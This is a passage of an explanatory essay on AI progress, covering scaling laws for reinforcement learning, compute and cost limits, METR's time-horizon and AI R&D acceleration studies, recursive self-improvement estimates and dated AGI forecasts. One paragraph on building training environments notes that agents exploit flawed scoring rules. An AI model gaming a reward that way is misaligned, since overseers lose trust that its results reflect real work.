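Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically why both laws work. In their simplified model, training mainly raises the probability that a language model picks a suitable strategy. As long as that probability rises by no more than 30 percentage points, both laws stay within about 1% of the true curve. This is a good reason to trust either law over a short range, but not over a long one. They say Meta reported log-linear gains in the training scores of its Muse Spark model, so the pattern also appears in commercial systems, but such gains could still stop being log-linear soon afterwards.

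### The "scaling wall"

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, extrapolated much further. The essay plots all the computation used in training, not only reinforcement learning, against accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It fits a sigmoid that levels off near 95%.

On Shukla's curve, a model reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ FLOP. A tenfold increase in computation adds about 12 percentage points at that level, about 3 points at 10²⁶ FLOP, and less than 1 point beyond 10²⁷ FLOP. The essay treats 90% as a stand-in for AGI and concludes that scale alone is no longer the way to reach AGI.

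The main weakness is that the curve is based on only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. A sigmoid has a starting level, a ceiling, a midpoint and a steepness, and two points can't determine all four. Anthropic hasn't published how much computation it used for Claude, so one of the two points is a guess. Shukla found that other families of curve converged at high computation, but they all level off, so their agreement is weak evidence that the data level off.

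Shukla took the rate of improvement, an exponent of 0.34, from a 2022 study of pretraining by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues. There, it describes how prediction error falls as a model gets more weights. When a developer increases both the weights and the training text, the exponent for total computation is less than half as large. A smaller exponent would spread the remaining gains over many more tenfold increases in computation, so progress would slow more gradually.

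The curve also fits known models badly. GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so according to the curve it should have scored above 90%, but neither GPT-4 Turbo nor any other model in Shukla's comparison had scored that high. Later models did better than GPT-4 mostly because their developers had better data and methods. Shukla accepts that such improvements can lift models above the curve and expects future progress to come from them.

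Results since December 2025 support only the narrowest version of the claim, that progress on a test slows as scores near the maximum. A model close to 90% on MMLU-Pro can gain at most about ten more points. But MMLU-Pro scores don't reflect GPT-6 Astra's progress on unfamiliar games or the machine-checked proofs from OpenAI's unreleased model. These results don't refute the claim that scale alone has diminishing returns, since developers changed their methods and data at the same time. They do show that slowing gains near the top of one test were a poor predictor of whether AI would keep improving.

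### Scores without a maximum

A rating with no upper limit makes it easier to tell whether a learner has stopped improving or has just reached the maximum score. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used such a rating in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* for agents that learned two video games from scratch. Starpilot is a space shooter, and Craftax is a game of exploring, fighting and making tools. The researchers had every pair of agents attempt the same levels separately, counted the higher score as a win, and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

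Ratings rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in training computation. A lead of that size means winning roughly four contests out of five. A law fitted to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP predicted ratings at 10¹⁹ FLOP fairly well, although both agents finished about 80 points below the prediction. The trend might be starting to flatten, or the researchers might have chosen slightly the wrong size for those agents. The average game score was much harder to predict than the rating.

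Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an Elo rating measures only how an agent compares with the others in the league. An agent's rating could keep rising even if it beat its predecessors by smaller and smaller margins in the game itself.

They also measured how large a network should be for a given budget. If M is the computation a network uses for each frame of the game, the best choice was approximately

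M ∝ C^0.44 in Starpilot and M ∝ C^0.43 in Craftax

With ten times as much compute, a developer should use a network about 2.7 times as large and train it on about 3.7 times as many frames. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the predicted network size was 31% too large in Starpilot and 3% too large in Craftax, but neither error reduced performance much.

A small network's performance will also level off with more training, even if the same method would make better use of the computation with a larger network. Zheng and colleagues followed their own rule and reached 54.0% on Craftax, against a previous best of 20.6%. They used a simple algorithm from 2016, but their agent saw 135 billion frames and the previous best agent saw only 4 billion, so the result doesn't show that agents now need less practice.

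The rule also failed once, in Craftax, where a larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴, and led again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suspect that agents first learned to fight, then stopped fighting as they learned to enter the dungeon for more reward. Replacing one skill with another doesn't require a larger network, and the smaller one had trained on more gameplay for the same computation. A developer who measured progress only during this switch would have drawn the wrong conclusion about network size. The researchers also doubt that every environment has a scaling law, and they tested only one algorithm, so their exponents may not apply to language models.

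### Why cheap growth had to end

A method can also stop improving because the next improvement would take too much compute. Reinforcement learning at first added very little to the compute used to train language models. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* put the typical amount of reinforcement learning in 2025 at 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, while the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total.

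Because reinforcement learning starts as such a small share of training, a developer could multiply it by ten and barely increase the total. The table shows how quickly that changes as reinforcement learning grows, with pretraining set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning before the increase | Total before | Total after ten times as much reinforcement learning | Total cost multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
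| 0.001 | 1.001 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* predicted that this phase would be short. The computation used for reinforcement learning was growing about tenfold every few months, and at that rate it would catch up with total training computation within perhaps a year. After that it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year.

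At fourfold growth a year, a tenfold increase in computation takes about 20 months, compared with the three to five months that The Decoder reports for the earlier phase. If each tenfold increase brings the same gain, as the log-linear law implies, progress from extra computation alone would slow by a factor of roughly four to seven, even before performance reached an asymptote.

### Ord's million-fold estimate

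In his 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to estimate how much each increase in reinforcement learning improved performance. He used two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One plots the model's accuracy on AIME, a school mathematics contest, against the amount of reinforcement learning it received. The other plots the same accuracy against the amount of computation the model used to reason about each answer, known as inference.

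Using 100 times as much computation for inference raised o1's accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, about half the gain. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much computation. A later chart for o1's successor, o3, fits this estimate fairly well, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in computation. OpenAI's other charts suggest that o3, with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, could match o1's performance using about a third as many tokens.

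Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining computation. Two earlier studies had estimated that a model needs about 1,000 times more inference to match such a step, which is three tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase requires 100 times more reinforcement learning, matching the step would require a million times more.

Developers may already have increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling total training computation. Ord argues that they can't do this again. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips and seems to have used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Multiplying that by a million would take a million new data centres of the same size and five years of the world's electricity.

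Ord therefore expected only one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5. A slightly later version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for a hundredfold increase and "another jump or two" in reasoning ability. Most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which customers pay for every time they use the model.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer reasoning accounts for much of what reinforcement learning has achieved, and that inference is often the more efficient way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve. It objects that Ord's estimate depends on a few points from charts with unnumbered axes. Ord's later version partly answers this by reproducing a copy of the o1 charts with relative amounts marked, which confirms the hundredfold range. But the data still come from one company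 and mostly from one mathematics contest.

The more important objection is that a better algorithm can make the line steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, their best recipe improved more than twice as fast as group relative policy optimisation, though at a much smaller scale than OpenAI's runs. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of its costs. Epoch AI thinks algorithms and training tasks have probably improved considerably since then.

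This matters a great deal because Ord's figure of a million is a power of ten whose exponent is a guess. If a better method doubled the steepness of the reinforcement learning line, each tenfold increase in inference would correspond to one tenfold increase in reinforcement learning instead of two. The same jump would then require a thousand times as much computation instead of a million. If budgets kept growing fourfold a year, a thousandfold increase would take about five years and a millionfold increase about ten. Both would be slow compared with the recent past, but a thousandfold increase is much easier to imagine.

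Epoch AI also doubts that long reasoning will stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the cost, even though each token was more expensive. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which uses a large collection of prices for running benchmarks, also found that costs fell remarkably fast.

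Benchmarks may exaggerate this trend. Developers often train small models to imitate large ones, and Epoch AI warns that such models do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest. The fall in cost also applies to abilities that some model already has, and doesn't by itself produce better ones.

Rising inference costs can also be misleading. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why models now use more computation per task. They may reason for longer about the same problem, or they may take on larger tasks. In a related post, Redwood Research estimates that leading models cost about 3% as much as a person on the longest tasks they complete half the time, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have got longer. If so, the cost of inference is a smaller obstacle than Ord's argument suggests,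 at least for now.

Ord's point about budgets is stronger than his million-fold estimate because it holds however steep the line is. Once reinforcement learning uses most of the computation spent on training, it can't keep growing faster than the total. Developers who want to maintain the earlier pace of improvement then need better algorithms, stronger pretrained models or more useful practice tasks. Khatri and colleagues found that better algorithms and stronger pretrained models can greatly raise the performance ceiling. The companies with the most experience of all three rarely publish how much each has contributed, so outsiders can't tell how much room for improvement is left.

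## How long it might take

An estimate of computation becomes a date once someone assumes how fast training runs will grow. One of the largest published estimates for a single run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If the largest run uses g times as much computation each year, the wait for a run of F FLOP is

years = ln(F / F₀) / ln g

where F₀ is the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of the starting run. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give past growth as four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history is 200 trillion times as much as Grok 4's run, but at fivefold growth the wait is only about 20 years.

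The table also applies the formula to Cotra's other estimates. Its fourth column assumes that better algorithms also reduce the computation needed by two-thirds each year. The last column assumes that spending stays flat and a dollar buys 40% more computation each year.

| Target | Multiple of Grok 4's run | Fivefold growth | Fivefold growth and better algorithms | Better chips only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
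| One lifetime, raw (10²⁴) | 1/500 | passed | passed | passed |
| One lifetime, adjusted (10²⁸) | 20 | 2 years | 1 year | 9 years |
| A search for a genome-sized design (3 × 10³³) | 6 million | 10 years | 6 years | 46 years |
| All of evolution (10⁴¹) | 200 trillion | 20 years | 12 years | 98 years |

Training computation can't keep growing fivefold a year for 20 years, because the money would run out. Suppose a run of Grok 4's size costs $500 million. If a dollar buys 40% more computation each year, spending has to grow about 3.6-fold a year to keep up the pace. In just under ten years, one training run would cost about $110 trillion, as much as the whole world economy produces in a year, and would still be roughly 35 million times too small to repeat evolution. Closing that gap with better chips alone would take another 50 years, even if the world spent its entire income on it.

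Power and chips may run short well before that, because power stations and chip factories take years to build. Isshiki (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added power and chip shortages and slow data-centre construction to its model in December 2025. The updated model predicts advanced AI about four years later than the previous version did.

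Better algorithms would shorten the time, but estimates of how much vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3, 3.5 or 10 each year. One study they cite found a factor of only 1.5 for small models and 2.5 for the largest, which suggests that some improvements work only in large models. All these figures are for language models. Hardly anyone is developing simulated evolution, and nobody has measured how fast it is becoming more efficient, so the 12 years in the table is a guess.

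The adjusted lifetime estimate would be reached much sooner. At fivefold growth, a developer would pass 10²⁸ FLOP around the middle of 2027. Outsiders might not notice, because since 2024 developers have published little about how much computation their training runs use. Passing it might not matter much, since Cotra thought this approach was unlikely to work.

It could take anywhere from about two years to most of a century, depending mainly on how much of evolution a developer has to repeat. If human text can replace most of that process, computation is probably not the limiting factor.

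### What more chips cannot speed up

Self-play in Go produces clear results many times a second, but a drug trial may take three years to show whether patients live longer. A developer with enough money could run a thousand trials at once and learn a great deal, but if each round of trials builds on the results of the last, there is time for only five rounds in 15 years.

Waiting limits the benefit of faster thinking. If a share w of a project's time goes on things that AI can't speed up, and AI does the rest s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

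1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Suppose a new drug takes 12 years to develop, eight of them in trials. An AI that did everything else a hundred times faster would cut the total to just over eight years. Better predictions could also reduce the number of failed trials, which would help more, but the AI would have to learn to make them from trials people had already run.

A business is harder still to learn from. A new shop may take two years to succeed or fail, and the result depends on the weather, the competition and luck as well as the plan. The owner can't run the same two years again with different prices. A simulation could run them a million times, but an agent would learn to sell to simulated customers, who may not behave like real ones.

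Sutton made a similar distinction in his interview with Patel. Patel asked why the training that enabled models to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad couldn't work in other subjects. Sutton replied that mathematics is mostly a matter of computing what follows from assumptions, whereas an agent has to learn what its actions will do from the world.

Long tasks slow down reinforcement learning even on a computer. An algorithm has to test the current policy before improving it, so many updates have to happen one after another. If training takes 1,000 updates in a row, it would last about a week with ten-minute tasks, 14 months with ten-hour tasks, and 83 years with month-long tasks. Running more attempts in parallel makes each update more reliable but doesn't remove the wait.

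Developers can avoid much of this if skills from short tasks carry over to long ones. Wang and colleagues' models learned to solve five-step problems by practising single steps. Developers can also reward intermediate results when they know which ones matter, as they did in Minecraft. Neither method helps much when a decision looks sensible for six months and then turns out to be a mistake.

Somebody also has to build the environments. Software projects often come with tests, which is one reason coding agents improved early. To train an agent to run a warehouse, a developer would have to simulate late deliveries, broken equipment and unreliable staff, and then write a scoring rule that the agent can't exploit. AI can do more and more of this work itself, but someone has to catch errors in the scoring rule, or the agent will learn the wrong thing.

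These delays are a weaker obstacle to general intelligence than they first appear. A competent doctor who has read about a few dozen drug trials can reason about the next one. A machine that learned as efficiently could become generally intelligent without waiting for many slow results, although it would still have to wait for them to discover new drugs. Current reinforcement learning needs far more practice than people do, so slow feedback delays it most.

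### What the measured trends show

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of progress on longer tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, from software steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems that take eight hours. It timed human experts on them and then gave the same tasks to AI models. In outline, it fits each model's results to the curve

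P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a task takes a skilled person and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the length at which it succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours refers to human working time, and the model may finish in minutes.

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. Its revised test of January 2026 showed faster growth since 2024, which the forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts at tenfold a year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses a doubling time of four to four and a half months. By May 2026, METR's tracker listed a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR warned there that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

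Sixteen hours is two working days. If the horizon kept doubling every four months from March 2026, when METR tested that model, it would reach a month of human work in spring 2027 and a year in mid-2028. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach them in early 2028 and spring 2030. Nobody can currently tell which rate models are following, because the test no longer has hard enough tasks.

Even a perfect measurement would not settle when AGI will arrive. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that we can learn little about AGI from the trend, because the tasks are a narrow sample of what people do. Progress has since been faster than that trend, but the objection still applies. The tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, and much human work has neither. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that they don't know what horizon would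 let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would.

METR has also introduced an "expenditure horizon", which compares the cost of AI agents with that of people. According to The Decoder, the measure shows a lot about what AI can do alone but very little about how much AI speeds up human researchers.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks so that it does not rely on one set of tasks. It assigns each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, chosen so that an S-shaped function of C − D matches the models' benchmark scores as closely as possible. When models reach the top of an easy benchmark, harder ones can still separate them. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. It had measured a similar rate over the previous year.

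Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that implies the index rises about 15 points for each tenfold increase in computation. More efficient algorithms have the same effect, because they let a developer do more with the same computation. If computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the index should rise by nearly 18 points a year, close to what Epoch AI observed. If computation stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the index would rise by only about 7 points a year. Even that may be optimistic, since Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress in algorithms has so far depended on ever larger amounts of computation.

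A point on the index has no fixed meaning in human terms, so one can't count the points left before AGI. The index also has the weaknesses of its benchmarks, which favour questions whose answers are easy to check.

The models that score highest on both measures were all trained on human text and then with reinforcement learning, so the trends are strong evidence that this method was still producing large gains in 2026, at least on well-specified tasks. They provide almost no evidence about reinforcement learning from scratch or evolutionary search, because no system built in either way comes near these scores. Neither measure tests whether an agent gets better at its job over several months by learning from its work.

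### When AI helps to build AI

All of these dates would move if AI systems took over much of the work of improving AI. Developers report large gains, but the size depends on what they measure. The Decoder (2026) reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was a fourfold gain, which Anthropic thought was somewhat too high. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that researchers who produced eight times as much code of the same quality would get more than twice as much done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

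People are poor judges of their own productivity. In an early 2025 experiment, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools and estimated that returning participants were 18% faster and new ones 4% faster, though both margins of error included no effect. The true gain may have been much larger, because the second experiment probably missed many of the developers and tasks that AI helped most.

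In autumn 2026 METR tried to measure the speed-up of a whole company. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and studied an internal version of the capabilities index, which included scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

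In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said they believed they were about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls little weight. Even if the employees were right, the company could be only twice as fast if AI didn't speed up about 45% of the work, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

There are good reasons for caution about the doubling. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index measures easily verified tasks and that earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR's *Independent Assessment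 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning for themselves.

Anthropic has since gone further than METR. Its safety policy sets a threshold where AI doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which the company declared the threshold met, based on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Anthropic was preparing to go public, so it had reasons both to disclose the risk and to appear ahead.

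A company can become twice as fast without starting a runaway process. For that, each improvement in AI has to lead to a further improvement at least as large. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three numbers:

r × e × c > 1

Here r is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, e is how much research effort grows when AI improves, and c is how much AI improves when algorithms improve. They estimate r by comparing growth rates. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year and research effort has grown at about the same rate, so r is about 1. If they measure AI by the Epoch index, c is about 6.5. The product of all three then exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index makes AI research more than about 15% more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

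They estimate from engineers' reports that the real figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. That makes the product about 0.6. A 1% improvement in algorithms then leads to a further 0.6%, which leads to about 0.35%, and so on, until the total levels off at around 2.4%. This speeds up AI research considerably, but research would slow down again if developers stopped adding people and chips.

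This conclusion is sensitive to the estimates used. One of the estimates they list is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still grew only threefold, r would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which is below the 9% they think developers have already reached. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation going to coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. If this means research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the data are poor, and they think the 9% is rising.

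A runaway process could also be brief. Suppose two programs each use half of the computation in training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that program's computation to almost nothing, training would still need about half as much computation as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of progress a growth spurt. They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code, from the broad ones that most jobs require. AI could become very good at improving its own algorithms while progressing much more slowly at work with delayed or unclear results.

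Computing power for experiments may be the tightest limit on how fast AI research can go. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computation in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A thousand AI systems doing research around the clock would soon have to wait for the same chips. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because it changed its mind several times during the investigation.

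*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can speed up in calendar time even when each improvement takes more work than the last, as long as the amount of work being done grows faster still. Copies of an AI model can do a lot of work quickly and share what they find. But some of the work has to happen in order, because a researcher often can't choose the next experiment before seeing the result of the last.

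### Dated forecasts

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that progress before 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. Others have given dates. The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from the public, and the *State of AI Report* is an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich.

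| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, and assembles a model car | October 2032 (median) |
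| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |

The 2027 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. An AI that can replace the researchers at Anthropic doesn't have to be a good lawyer. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score the *State of AI Report*'s prediction when it doesn't define its terms. Benaich does grade the report's predictions, and he counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

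The rest of the gap depends largely on whether progress in AI research spreads quickly to other work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their dates mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. They take the study to mean that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%. They then extrapolated several trends, including the research judgement of AI models, the gains that employees report and the share of Anthropic's tasks that AI performs. Most of these methods gave a date in 2027, and one gave mid-2028.

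The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on about a year of data from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's acceleration turns out to be temporary, those methods will all be wrong.

The group has also changed its forecasts a lot. According to Isshiki, its December 2025 model predicted an automated coder, an AI that can do nearly all software development, in May 2031. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the group's members judged progress to be about two-thirds as fast as in *AI 2027*. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known member, had moved his own estimate for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group now expects a more demanding milestone in 2027. It deserves credit for updating in public, but its forecast has moved by four years in 11 months and should carry wide margins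 of error.

Other forecasters have usually expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events, underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) notes that Metaculus forecasters expected AGI around 2070 as recently as 2020. This record is a reason to expect AGI somewhat before 2050. It is weaker evidence for AGI as early as 2027, because most predictions that people can already score are about benchmarks and revenue, which change sooner than whole occupations do as AI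 improves.

Developers could also decide to wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable, and asked Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either of the company's own delays. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, or roughly one every six weeks. A 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by up to a third, and a 60-day wait could more than double it, though researchers would still have the previous model to work with.

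Several prominent researchers expect a longer wait because they think current methods are missing something. Karpathy said in 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. His main concerns were that models don't learn continually and that they learn too little from each attempt during reinforcement learning. Many small improvements could bring progress on both, so his estimate would shorten if agents began to remember and use what they learned at work.

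Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is more doubtful that scale will be enough. In a November 2025 interview he predicted that making models a hundred times larger would improve them but not transform what they can do. He thinks they generalise much worse than people, and estimated that a system that learns as well as a human is five to twenty years away. The gains of 2026 count somewhat against his view of scale, but developers also changed their methods, as he said they would have to.

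LeCun's objection is that an intelligent machine needs to learn how objects and people behave by observing them, and that text is a poor substitute. If he is right, AI could keep succeeding at mathematics and programming for years while robots remained clumsy. That would delay the Metaculus milestone, which includes assembling a model car, more than the Forecasting Research Institute's, which excludes physical work.

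Sutton disagrees with starting from a language model. He told Patel that a language model has no goal in the world, so nothing that happens to it can show that what it said was wrong. Patel answered that a model trained to solve mathematics problems does have a goal, and that human text gives it a good enough start to succeed some of the time. Sutton accepted that starting from human knowledge needn't be harmful in principle, but said that in practice researchers become attached to that approach, and methods that learn from experience overtake theirs. The models of 2026 are evidence for Patel's view, since reinforcement learning greatly improved them after they had learned from text. Sutton could still be right about continual learning, and in that case nobody can calculate a date for general intelligence from the growth of training runs.
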